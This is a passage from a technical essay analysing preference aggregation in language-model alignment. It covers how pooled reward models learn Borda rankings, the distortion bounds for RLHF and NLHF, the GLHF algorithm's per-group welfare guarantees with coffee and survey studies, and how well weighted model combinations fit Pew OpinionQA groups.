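For the group at 0.25, with the large group as *j*, the inequality gives 0.58, which is the exact error. For a single yes-or-no question, the inequality is exact for every group as long as *j* is the group at the far end, on the other side of the average.

An earlier version of Theorem 1 had no such condition. Its bound was proportional to the group's average distance from all the groups, weighted by their shares, which is positive whenever the group differs from any other. That bound can't hold in general, because a group exactly at the average loses nothing from pooling, however far away the others are. Chakraborty and colleagues credit two other researchers with finding a bug in the earlier proof of Lemma 1.

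The current proof also contains a slip. Its second-to-last line has the squared distance between the weights, but the last line substitutes the bound from Lemma 1 without squaring it. Squaring the bound changes ε(1 − $\eta_u$) to ε²(1 − $\eta_u$)², so for the group at 0.2 in the three-group example, the factor falls from 0.28 to 0.08. The gap is still positive, but its guaranteed size is smaller than published.

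That size is tiny in any case. A language model spreads its probability over a huge number of possible texts, so the least likely response has a probability close to zero, which makes *L* very large and the bound close to zero. "Impossibility" here means only that the gap can't be exactly zero, and it may be too small to notice. The problem isn't specific to a single reward either. If two groups have different best language models, no one model can be best for both, including the one produced by MaxMin-RLHF, the group-robust method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose.

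The theorem also assumes that one reward model can represent the pooled preferences, which is often false. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that a mixture of groups that each follow the Bradley–Terry model need not follow it. For example, suppose half of the population scores three responses 0, 3 and 6, and the other half scores them 0, 3 and 0. Both halves prefer the second response to the first with probability 0.95. Their opposite preferences between the second and third average to 0.5, so a pooled model that fits these two pairs must give the second and third responses the same score. It would then predict that the third beats the first with probability 0.95, but the true probability is 0.75. No set of scores fits all three pairs, so the pooled model can't correctly learn even the average preferences.

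### What a pooled model learns from comparisons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, even when its scores can't reproduce the average preferences. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When training has reached the lowest possible loss, nudging one response's score up or down can't reduce the loss further. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each response *y*,

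$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} \;=\; \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left-hand side is the predicted win rate of *y* against the alternatives *z* in the data, and the right-hand side is its actual win rate. A response's predicted win rate rises with its score, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. A real reward model has to generalise from a sparse sample, so its scores will only roughly follow the Borda count.

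The Borda count doesn't always favour the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but A wins only 60 per cent of its comparisons, while B wins 70 per cent because everyone prefers it to C. B therefore gets the top score. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. A compromise that no group strongly dislikes can beat the favourite of a narrow majority, which protects minorities in some cases and produces bland responses in others.

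How developers prepare the labels affects both the model's ranking and its errors. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The model then learns the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, and A comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result that, when a single evaluator labels each comparison, a response that a majority prefers to every alternative also ranks first. Majority labels also increase the errors from pooling. In the example with a 70 per cent majority, enough annotators per question would turn the 0.65 into a unanimous yes, doubling the minority's error from 0.35 to 0.70.

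Comparisons also lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's rankings. Someone whose life depends on a response can rank it no higher than first, and someone who only mildly prefers it can rank it first too.

One example is a company's chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of utility from the extra reading, while the rest each gain 20. Showing the information adds an average of 3.2 units per user, but users prefer other content in 80 per cent of comparisons.

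The pooled ranking matches average utility when individual deviations from the average are noise that follows the same distribution for every response. When parties or religions disagree, a group's deviation depends on the content of the response, so this condition fails. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even if the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. They are wary of simply giving strong preferences more weight, though, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

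They tested pooling on a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. In one half, raters had chosen the more helpful of two responses, and in the other half the more harmless. The "groups" were therefore two sets of instructions rather than two kinds of people, but the problem was the same because nothing in the data showed which instructions applied. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half predicted the choices there with 72.6 per cent accuracy. One trained only on the harmlessness half was tested on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers) and scored the harmful response above a safe one in 3.7 per cent of cases. The pooled model's accuracy on helpfulness was 68.2 per cent, but it scored the harmful response higher in 25.1 per cent of the jailbreak cases. Pooling thus worsened results much more for harmlessness than for helpfulness, even though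 the two halves were equally large.

### The average score as a target

Shirali and colleagues argue that when one language model has to serve everyone, its developer should maximise the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size. They favour this average because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Adding ten to all of one group's scores leaves the ranking by average score unchanged but could change which group appears worst off, so a rule that maximises the lowest group score could give different results for the same preferences. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this problem. The result does not affect worst-group error as measured here, which compares probabilities rather than scores.

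A pooled model can be far from this target. In one of their examples, 90 per cent of people slightly favour response 2, scoring it 1 against 0.5 for response 1. The other 10 per cent find response 2 offensive and score it −10 against 0.5. Response 1 has the higher average score, 0.5 against −0.1, but 56 per cent of comparisons favour response 2, so the pooled model ranks response 2 first. By the two-group rule, the pooled prediction is off by 0.06 for the majority and 0.56 for the minority.

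The opposite failure is also possible. In another example, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average score but the highest Borda count, although they win barely more than 50 per cent of comparisons against either other length.

Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, has the same flaw. Shirali and colleagues prove that it also raises the probability of responses in the order of their Borda counts, so the result depends on which alternatives the developer happened to sample. In one example with two equally large groups that have different favourites, raising the share of a third response from 2 to 4 per cent of the sample reverses the order of the two favourites, even though neither group's preferences have changed. Collecting more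 data would not fix this. Language models tend to produce many variants of the same answer, so the mix of alternatives in a real dataset may depend as much on the model that generated them as on the developer's decisions.

No algorithm can recover the average score from anonymous comparisons. If 60 per cent of people choose A over B with probability 0.82, and 40 per cent do so with probability 0.02, A wins half the time overall. The scores behind these choices favour B by 0.65 on average, because the smaller group's preference is much stronger. In a second population with A and B swapped, A still wins half the time, but the average score favours A by 0.65. The two populations produce identical data on this pair, even though A and B should be ranked in opposite orders by average score.

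If the developer knows which pairs of labels came from the same person, it can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct for it. If every group labels every comparison, the developer can learn the best language model exactly, but with more than three groups, any direct method that does so must discard every comparison on which the groups disagree. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for using ternary preferences instead of relying on binary comparisons.

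Shirali and colleagues also measured the loss in a simulation with Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They relabelled real pairs of responses as if three types of user had judged them, one preferring long texts, one medium and one short. A pooled reward model agreed with the average score on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. With labels on which all three types agreed, the figure was 93.9 per cent. Pooling therefore lowered agreement by about four points, even though the three types had incompatible preferences. Agreement with the average is a lenient test, however, because it doesn't measure how each type fared.

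### A test on Pew surveys by party

Shirali and colleagues examined how often the problem arises with real opinions, using 19 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. They grouped respondents by the party they belong to or lean towards, treated each possible answer to a question as a response, and calculated each group's scores from how often it chose each answer. From these scores they ranked the answers twice, first by average score and then by the Borda count that a pooled model would learn.

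On one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. About 45 per cent were on the Republican side, 48 per cent on the Democratic side and 7 per cent on neither. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was no group's top answer. The average score ranked "not at all likely" first, which was the Republicans' top answer. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner.

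The other discrepancies Shirali and colleagues display all concern Joe Biden, his administration's response to the coronavirus or Kamala Harris, topics on which one would expect the parties to be far apart. On most questions, though, the two rankings agreed, and they suggest that this is because the parties often gave very similar answers. They also found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking on 306 of the 1,519 questions they checked (20 per cent) and the top answer on 136 (9 per cent).

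These figures are reassuring about the choice between two ways of averaging, but less so about the worst group, because both rankings can agree and still go against a minority. In the first example of this section, the average score and the Borda count both favour yes, although 30 per cent of people lean towards no. The score here is the logarithm of an answer's share, so if one party almost never gives an answer, that greatly lowers its average. The ranking by average could be different if the shares themselves were the utilities, as Collina and colleagues define them. Nobody in these surveys compared two answers; Shirali and colleagues inferred the comparisons from what people said about themselves. They also split people only by party, so the results don't carry over to religious or income groups.

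### When disagreement costs a group something

Errors from pooling do no harm when the groups have the same favourite. If 70 per cent of people prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.6, the pooled prediction of 0.81 is off by 0.21 for the minority, but the system picks A, which both groups prefer. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the minority's error is only 0.14, but the system still picks A when the minority prefers B. Treating preference probabilities as utilities, the minority loses 0.2. The loss grows with the strength of the minority's preference, and is 0.4 with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3.

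Training can turn a mild disagreement into a one-sided result. In the case with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the pooled prediction is 0.54, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.16 points for A. In theory, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.16/\beta}$, where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is 0.05 and the starting model produced the two responses equally often, the trained model produces A about 96 per cent of the time, although the population was split 54 to 46. Halpern and colleagues warn that small aggregation errors in the reward can become large errors in the language model.

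Pooling works better for small groups whose views are close to average. A separate model for each group has no pooling error, but it relies on that group's answers alone. With 50 respondents, an estimate of a share near one half is typically off by about 0.07. If the group makes up 2 per cent of the data and differs from everyone else by 0.05, the pooled prediction is off by slightly less than 0.05, so it beats the separate estimate. If the difference is 0.30, the pooled prediction is off by 0.29, and the separate estimate is much better even with only 50 answers.

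## Welfare guarantees for each group from pairwise comparisons

A developer who knows which group each comparison came from can avoid the error from pooling groups. But the comparisons don't measure how strongly members of a group prefer one option over another, and a guarantee about the group's welfare (its members' average utility) depends on that.

### What a comparison leaves out

As in the Pell Grant example, someone who always picks the response she likes better reveals the order of her preferences but not their strength. Most people are less consistent, and how often they pick one response over another is evidence of how strongly they prefer it. A person who picks A over B 98 times out of 100 probably values A much more than B, while one who picks A 55 times probably sees little difference.

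If each person answers only one question, an even split could come from a population that doesn't care or from two halves with strong and opposite preferences, as Halpern and colleagues point out. In some models of preferences, two questions per person are enough to tell these cases apart. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how much welfare can be lost because of the missing information. In its model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that they choose one response over another, with β times each response's utility as its score.

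β, which was a penalty weight in the previous section, here measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. A fixed policy gives everyone the same mix of responses. Distortion is the welfare of the best fixed policy divided by the welfare of the learned policy, so a distortion of 2 means that people get half the welfare they would under the best fixed policy. A method's guarantee is its distortion in the worst possible population.

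### The smallest loss any method can guarantee

Suppose that β is 4 and that 9.4 per cent of people value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and the others at 0.05. Every pairwise comparison then comes out 50–50, so nothing in the data distinguishes A, even though its average utility is 0.094 and that of each other response is 0.045. With a hundred responses, a method can find A only by luck and will usually deliver less than half the available welfare.

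Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\kappa = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

even with unlimited data. The limit gets worse as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices reveal less about strength.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | κ | Share of the best welfare guaranteed |
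|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 20% |

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time, and it doesn't score responses. If a group's preferences form a symmetric cycle, like the three-response cycle in the first section, NLHF produces each response a third of the time.

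The proof is short. For any two utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1, the chance that a response worth *u* beats one worth *v*, minus the chance that it loses, is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Bigl(u - \frac{v}{\kappa}\Bigr)$$

This expression is linear, so it still holds when we average over people with different tastes and replace utility with welfare. The NLHF policy wins at least as often as it loses against the best policy. Its welfare *W* and the best welfare *W*\* therefore satisfy $W - W^*/\kappa \ge 0$, so the distortion is at most κ. The argument works for any starting model and any limit on how far training may move from it.

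### What RLHF can lose

If nothing keeps the language model near its starting point, RLHF trains it to always produce the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most κ², which is 4.3 when β is 4. For large β, the guarantee is no better than about β, twice the figure for NLHF.

Limiting how far the model can drift from its starting point can make RLHF much worse. In one construction, nearly everyone values response C at 1, A at 1/β and B at 0, while a small minority wants only B. Almost all the comparisons involve C, but the starting model almost never produces C, so in practice training can only choose between A and B. Both usually lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because the minority strongly prefers it, so B gets a higher score than A and RLHF moves the model towards B. If β is 4, a minority of 6 per cent is enough to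 cause this, and people get about a quarter of the welfare they could have had. If β is 10, a minority of 0.02 per cent is enough, and they get about a five-hundredth.

Direct preference optimisation is equivalent to RLHF in this model and has the same distortion. If developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, the distortion of both methods can be arbitrarily large for any β.

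*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favorable view of RLHF, tracing the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model produces. Without this mismatch, RLHF with clipped scores (extreme scores are cut off) has a distortion proportional to β at worst, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, the bound also grows with the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model produces it. Developers often compare responses that their own model wrote, so the exponential case may be rare in practice.

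### From the population to its groups

These bounds all apply to average welfare across the whole population, so they guarantee nothing for a subgroup. Suppose that 90 per cent of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and B at 1. A policy that always produces A has an average welfare of 0.9. No fixed policy can do better, so its distortion is 1, the lowest possible value. But the minority gets zero welfare, so the distortion for that group is infinite.

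*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list fixed before training. The guarantee is for personalised systems and compares each group's welfare with what the group would get from the fixed policy that is best for that group.

If no two groups overlap, a developer can run NLHF on each. But a low-income Catholic Democrat belongs to three groups, and the policies trained for them may conflict. She can receive only one policy. Training a policy for every combination of groups would avoid the conflict but leave too little data for each. The five OpinionQA partitions described earlier contain 32 groups but 7,200 possible combinations, so a survey wave with 5,000 respondents would have less than one person per combination on average.

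### One candidate policy per group

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one candidate policy and one weight for each group. All the candidates begin as copies of the starting policy. Each training user then provides a single comparison:

1. The algorithm mixes the candidate policies of the user's groups. Groups with larger weights and faster learning rates count for more.
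2. It draws one response from this mixture and another at random from the remaining responses, and the user picks one.
3. It gives the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one. If the mixture produces the winner with probability 0.3 and the loser with probability 0.1, the scores are 0.25 and −0.75. The mixture's own average score is then 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0, as it is after every comparison.
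4. Each of the user's groups shifts its candidate policy towards the winner and away from the loser. A group's weight rises if its candidate would have scored above zero, and falls if it would have scored below. Groups she doesn't belong to stay as they were.

The steps get smaller as a group accumulates evidence. After training, a new user gets the average of the mixtures the algorithm would have given someone in the same groups during training.

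The scores in step 3 leave the total weight unchanged, and adjustments to the learning rates add only a little to it. If one group's candidate kept beating the mixture, its weight would outgrow the total, so no candidate can beat the mixture by much for long. Each candidate also learns to do nearly as well in its own group as any fixed policy could. Therefore, no fixed policy can beat the final policy by much in any group.

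The theorem makes this precise. Take any permitted fixed policy and average over group *k*. With high probability, that policy's win rate against the trained policy exceeds its loss rate by at most

$$\gamma_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{n_k}} + \frac{8RH}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the expected number of training comparisons from the group and *R* is the number of responses minus one. *H* grows with the permitted drift, and grows slowly with the number of groups and the required confidence. If the algorithm chose pairs at random, *R* would be the number of possible pairs, which is larger whenever there are more than two responses.

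Small groups get weaker guarantees. The first term is five times as large for a group with 2 per cent of the population as for a group with half the population. This term is sampling error, so more comparisons reduce it. However, with four responses, six groups, 95 per cent confidence and the drift limit from the experiments below, the theorem requires nearly 200,000 comparisons from a group to bring $\gamma_k$ down to 0.1, or almost ten million in total if the group is 2 per cent of the population. The theorem's constants come from a worst-case proof, and the algorithm may need far fewer comparisons in practice.

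The inequality from the NLHF proof turns $\gamma_k$ into a guarantee about welfare. For every group at once,

$$W_k \;\ge\; \frac{W_k^*}{\kappa} - \frac{2\gamma_k}{\beta}$$

where $W_k^*$ is the welfare of the best fixed policy for the group. With enough data the last term vanishes and each group's distortion is at most κ, the same limit as for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor in general, because group membership might reveal nothing about what people like.

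A guarantee for each group doesn't imply an equally good one for the whole population. Suppose three equally large sets of people all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first two sets and another contains the last two. A policy that gives A only to the middle set achieves half of the best possible welfare for each group but only a third for the population, because the middle set counts towards both groups. Including the whole population as one of the groups extends the guarantee to it.

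### Agreement inside a group

The factor κ allows for groups whose members want completely different things. A more united group can expect more. Let $r_k$ be the welfare the group would have if each member got her own favourite response, minus $W_k^*$. Brodkey and colleagues' Theorem 7 then gives

$$W_k \;\ge\; W_k^* - (\kappa-1)\,r_k - \frac{2\kappa\,\gamma_k}{\beta}$$

The proof applies the same inequality to how far each response falls short of a person's favourite, rather than to the utilities. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the policy is allowed to always produce it, $r_k$ is zero and the distortion approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. The strength of preferences doesn't matter in that case, because their order is enough to find the favourite.

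Suppose β is 4, members' favourites are worth 0.90 to them on average, and the best fixed policy gives them 0.85. With unlimited data, the group gets at least 0.85 − 1.07 × 0.05 ≈ 0.80, so the distortion is at most 1.07. The general bound guarantees only 0.41.

Disagreement within a group does not add to approximation error, but in this bound it lowers the welfare a developer can guarantee the group. A tight limit on the policy's drift also lowers the guarantee, even when all members agree, because $r_k$ is positive if the policy can't move far enough to always produce their favourite response.

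Brodkey and colleagues illustrate the value of informative groups with two equally common types of people and two responses. One type values the responses at 1 and 0, the other at 0 and 1. Every fixed policy has a welfare of 0.5. If the listed groups separate the types, a policy can give each type its favourite and reach a welfare of 1, so its distortion for the population as a whole is 0.5. A distortion below 1 is possible because the benchmark is a fixed policy. If the groups don't separate the types, $r_k$ is 0.5 for the population as a whole. At β = 4, Theorem 7 then gives no guarantee, and the general bound guarantees 0.24.

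Grouping people by party or religion is therefore useful to the extent that members of the same group share favourites. Group-robust training instead minimises the loss of the worst group, and it can leave the other groups far from the best they could have.

### The coffee study

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They used part of the data to choose groups and analysed the other 3,369 respondents. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise at 4 or lower, parents, and people who work from home. Ratings served as utilities, with 1 counted as 0 and 5 as 1. The algorithms received only one simulated comparison per respondent, which the higher-rated coffee always won, with ties broken at random. Brodkey and colleagues then measured each policy's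 welfare on respondents left out of training.

A parallel study used answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion of the worst group in both studies.

| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained policy, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

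A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst group got about 78 per cent of the welfare its best fixed policy would have given it. With GLHF it got about 93 per cent. The difference in distortion was 0.20, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 0.25. The population as a whole did no worse with GLHF, as its distortion was 0.99, compared with 1.01 with NLHF.

For the worst-off group in the coffee data, both methods that learned a single policy for everyone did worse than no training. They raised the welfare of the population but lowered that of several subgroups. When Brodkey and colleagues let NLHF move farther from the untrained policy, it served the population better but served people over 45, women and less expert drinkers worse. In the data reserved for choosing groups, these three groups' preferences between pairs of coffees had correlated negatively with those of the whole sample, so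 more training towards the average took the policy away from what they liked.

The theorems don't explain these results. When the higher-rated coffee always wins, β and κ are both infinite. The training sets were also far too small for the guarantee. Each contained about 435 people aged 45 and over, for whom $\gamma_k$ is about 2.5 at 95 per cent confidence, although a difference between win and loss rates cannot exceed 1. With simulated choices at β = 4, the worst-group distortions were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF, both well below the worst-case limit of 2.07. In the noisiest settings (β ≤ 1), a version of GLHF that queried random pairs did slightly worse than the untrained policy.

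Some of the remaining distortion is probably sampling error. Brodkey and colleagues chose each group's benchmark policy using the test ratings, and each test set had only about 48 people aged 45 and over. Even a policy that was ideal for the wider group would tend to fall short of a benchmark fitted to those 48 people. This affects all four methods, so it matters less for comparing them.

The choice of groups favors GLHF. Brodkey and colleagues picked the groups by judgment, partly because some disagreed with the population, and groups with more typical tastes would have less to gain. They had also explored the coffee data before setting part of it aside. The intervals don't account for this exploration or for how the groups were chosen.

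Distortion also depends on what counts as zero utility. If one policy gives a group an average utility of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, the ratio is 1.20. If the lowest rating were worth 0.5 instead of 0, and the highest were still worth 1, the same two policies would give 0.80 and 0.75, a ratio of 1.07.

### The study with synthetic ratings

In the study of answers, all ratings came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, rather than from people. The model rated six answers, four correct and two false, while taking on 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The untrained policy did badly because it gave a false answer a third of the time.

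The model rated each answer separately. Brodkey and colleagues then shuffled the ratings within each persona and combined them into 1,664 artificial respondents, of whom they analysed 1,497. Each respondent is therefore a set of unrelated ratings rather than a person with consistent tastes. Four other shuffles gave almost the same advantage over the version with a single group. The personas explicitly stated preferred style and technical background, and these traits defined four of the five subgroups, so subgroup membership predicted preferences unusually well. Membership in real demographic groups may predict them much less well.

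Both studies compared GLHF with methods that ignore groups, so they don't show that it beats other methods that use group labels. Their options, four coffees and six answers to one question, are also much simpler than the range of texts a chatbot can produce. The theory covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and doesn't address how preferences carry over to new prompts.

Neither study grouped people by party, religion or income. GLHF would need data on these memberships both during training and whenever someone uses the system, and many users may not want to give a chatbot that information. How much such groups would gain depends on how far their preferences differ from everyone else's and how much their own members agree.

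## Fitting each group's survey answers with combinations of language models

In a market of competing AI providers, a group's guarantee depends on how closely some weighted combination of the providers' utilities matches the group's own utility. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina and colleagues measured this match on OpinionQA, treating social groups as users, existing language models as providers and survey questions as states of the world.

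Collina and colleagues used two survey waves and divided respondents in nine ways, by ideology, party, religion, income, education, age, race, region and sex. The 2017 wave has 77 questions about gender and 4,867 respondents. The 2021 wave has 104 questions and 2,596 respondents. It is mainly a foreign policy survey, although Collina and colleagues describe its topics as the economy and democracy. Pew Research Center wrote it up in *Majority of Americans Confident in Biden's Handling of Foreign Policy* (2021).

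OpinionQA includes predictions from nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all released before March 2023, so the results describe a small and dated market. The models range from 350 million to 178 billion parameters, by Santurkar and colleagues' count.

When answer shares are used as the groups' utilities, a provider's utility is the probability its model gives to each group's answer, averaged over the groups in the partition. This average is exactly a sum with one term per group, so the provider-side error $\varepsilon_P$ is zero and only the group's own error, $\varepsilon_U$, remains.

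That is an assumption about companies that the data don't establish. A model can predict that 60 per cent of people will oppose a policy without the company behind it wanting its users to oppose the policy. The experiment tests only whether the models' predictions are varied enough to reproduce each group's opinions when combined. Collina and colleagues also tried two other ways of turning predictions into utilities, one logarithmic and one that penalises overconfidence, and found the same general patterns.

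### How the fit works

For each group *g*, the method looks for one weight per model, plus a constant, that together bring the predictions as close as possible to the group's answers:

$$\min_{w_j \ge 0,\; c} \; \sum_{q,\,a} \Bigl( p_g(a \mid q) - \sum_j w_j\, f_j(a \mid q) - c \Bigr)^2$$

Here $f_j(a \mid q)$ is the probability that model *j* gives to answer *a*. The weights don't have to add up to one, so the method can scale a model's predictions up or down. The proof of the guarantee requires the weights to be nonnegative, so the method can't reverse a model's predictions.

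Suppose two models predict the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Model A predicts 80 per cent yes on the first question and 50 per cent on the second. Model B predicts 50 per cent and 80 per cent. If a group answers yes 70 per cent of the time on the first question and 60 per cent on the second, a weight of two thirds on A and one third on B reproduces these rates exactly.

A group might answer yes 70 per cent of the time on the first question but only 30 per cent on the second. Neither model leans towards no on the second question, and any weight on B would pull the prediction further towards yes. The best fit gives A a weight of two thirds and B a weight of zero, which predicts 70 per cent and 50 per cent. The error on the second question is 0.20, and the RMSE over all four answers is 0.14. Adding a third model that predicted 50 per cent and 20 per cent would eliminate the error, even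 though that model doesn't match the group on either question.

With nine models and only 77 questions, a fit could look good by chance. Collina and colleagues therefore split the questions into five parts, chose the weights on four, measured the error on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The held-out questions come from the same survey, so this checks whether the weights carry over from one gender question to another, but not whether they carry over from gender to foreign policy.

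### Which groups are hardest to fit

Weighted combinations of models fitted the groups' survey answers better than the best single model or a simple average. The error fell as Collina and colleagues added models, but each addition reduced it by less. For race and sex in the 2021 wave, a simple average of many models did almost as well as the optimised weights. Optimising the weights helped more for religion and party, where the groups differ more from each other.

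Some groups remained harder to fit than others:

| Partition | Groups in OpinionQA | Hardest group to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 5 | Very conservative, in both waves |
| Religion | 12 | Protestant in 2017, agnostic in 2021 |
| Income | 5 | $100,000 or more, in 2021 |

The hardest groups to fit had an RMSE modestly above the mean of their partition, by between 5 and 20 per cent. If the mean were 0.20, the hardest group would have an RMSE between 0.21 and 0.24, and every group would share most of that error. On these figures, a market that fitted everyone better would help the very conservative more than one that only reduced their error to the level of the other groups.

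The religious group that was hardest to fit changed with the survey, which suggests that difficulty depends on both the group and the topic. This dependence on topic also makes the errors somewhat optimistic, because each survey wave had its own weights, while the guarantee requires one set that works for everything a user might ask about.

Protestants are the largest religious group in the US, so their place at the top of the 2017 list is unlikely to be due to a small sample. Differences among the small religious groups could be.

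The theorems use the largest error. Collina and colleagues argue that the RMSE can be a good proxy for it when there are few questions and answers, as here, but the two measures can rank groups differently. Suppose a fit is off by 0.10 on every answer for one group, while for another it is exact on 95 per cent of answers and off by 0.40 on the rest. The first group has the larger RMSE, 0.10 against 0.09, but the second group's largest error is four times as big. So although the very conservative group has the largest RMSE, a different group could have the weakest guarantee.

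### Being within reach of the models and being served by one

A group can have a low error in this experiment even if no existing model suits it. Suppose a group splits evenly on a question, one model predicts 90 per cent yes and another predicts 10 per cent yes. The average of the two is exactly right, so the approximation error is zero, but each model is off by 40 percentage points. People can't use the average directly, so it helps the group only through competition, if the companies' aims match their models' predictions and the market reaches an equilibrium.

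The worst-matched groups differ when each model is compared with the groups on its own. Santurkar and colleagues did this for nine models over all 15 waves, using a measure that also accounts for how far apart the answers are on a scale. Among the five ideological groups, the very liberal had the worst match for five of the models and the very conservative for the other four. Protestants were among the religious groups that OpenAI's untuned models matched best. These results don't contradict those from the combined fit, because the measures and the surveys differ. But a company would learn little from the combined fit about which groups its own model fits badly.

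### Concentrated opinions produce larger errors

Part of the difference between groups may come from how the RMSE works. A prediction that gives every answer the same probability has an RMSE of 0.40 for a group that splits (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) over three answers, but only 0.05 for a group that splits (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The prediction contains no information about either group, yet its error is eight times larger for the group whose members agree more.

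The same thing happens with real predictions. For a least-squares fit with a constant, measured on the questions used for fitting,

$$\text{RMSE}_g = s_g \sqrt{1 - R_g^2}$$

where $s_g$ is the standard deviation of the group's answer shares and $R_g^2$ is the proportion of their variance that the combination explains. A group with concentrated opinions has a large $s_g$. If the models capture the pattern of two groups' opinions equally well, the more concentrated group still has the larger RMSE.

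Concentration magnifies the models' errors, but it doesn't make a group impossible to fit. If the models' predictions have exactly the right pattern but are too weak, larger weights will scale them up to match the group's answers.

Small differences in how much a group's members agree could produce differences in RMSE as large as those Collina and colleagues found. On a yes-or-no question, $s_g$ is the distance between the group's share of yes answers and one half. If most groups split 70 to 30 and one group splits 74 to 26, that group's RMSE will be 20 per cent larger for the same $R_g^2$, enough to account for the top of the reported range.

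The theorems are about the absolute error, so an error of 0.40 counts the same for the guarantee whether or not the group's members agree with one another. But the cause matters for anyone who wants to reduce the error, because a large RMSE might not mean that the models represent a group's views especially poorly.

### Are the very conservative hard to fit because they agree?

Concentration is probably not the whole explanation. It would require the very conservative to be more united than the very liberal, and most of the available evidence suggests they are less united.

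Pew Research Center split both parties by ideology on several questions from the 2021 wave. Asked whether other countries would see the US more positively or more negatively with Joe Biden as president, liberal Democrats split 97 to 3 and conservative Republicans 31 to 66. A uniform guess would be off by 0.47 for the liberals and 0.18 for the conservatives. The two groups' answers were about equally concentrated on two other questions, with errors of 0.25 for the liberals and 0.22 for the conservatives on whether working with other countries can solve many of the nation's problems, and 0.21 and 0.20 on how much confidence people had in Biden's handling of world affairs. Ninety per cent of liberal Democrats wanted the US to share world leadership, compared with 66 per cent of conservative Republicans.

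These are a handful of the 104 questions, and several are about a Democratic president in his first weeks in office. Conservative Republicans are also a much broader group than people who call themselves very conservative. But Ondish and Stern (2018), in *Liberals Possess More National Consensus on Political Attitudes in the United States*, found a similar pattern in 40 years of survey data, with more agreement among liberals than among conservatives.

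Kling, in *Lilliana Mason watch*, quotes a study by Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock, which found that more extreme supporters on the left and right usually vary more than moderates in their values, attitudes to immigrants and trust in institutions. If that holds for Pew's questions, answers at the ideological extremes should be less concentrated, and so slightly easier to fit, than those in the middle.

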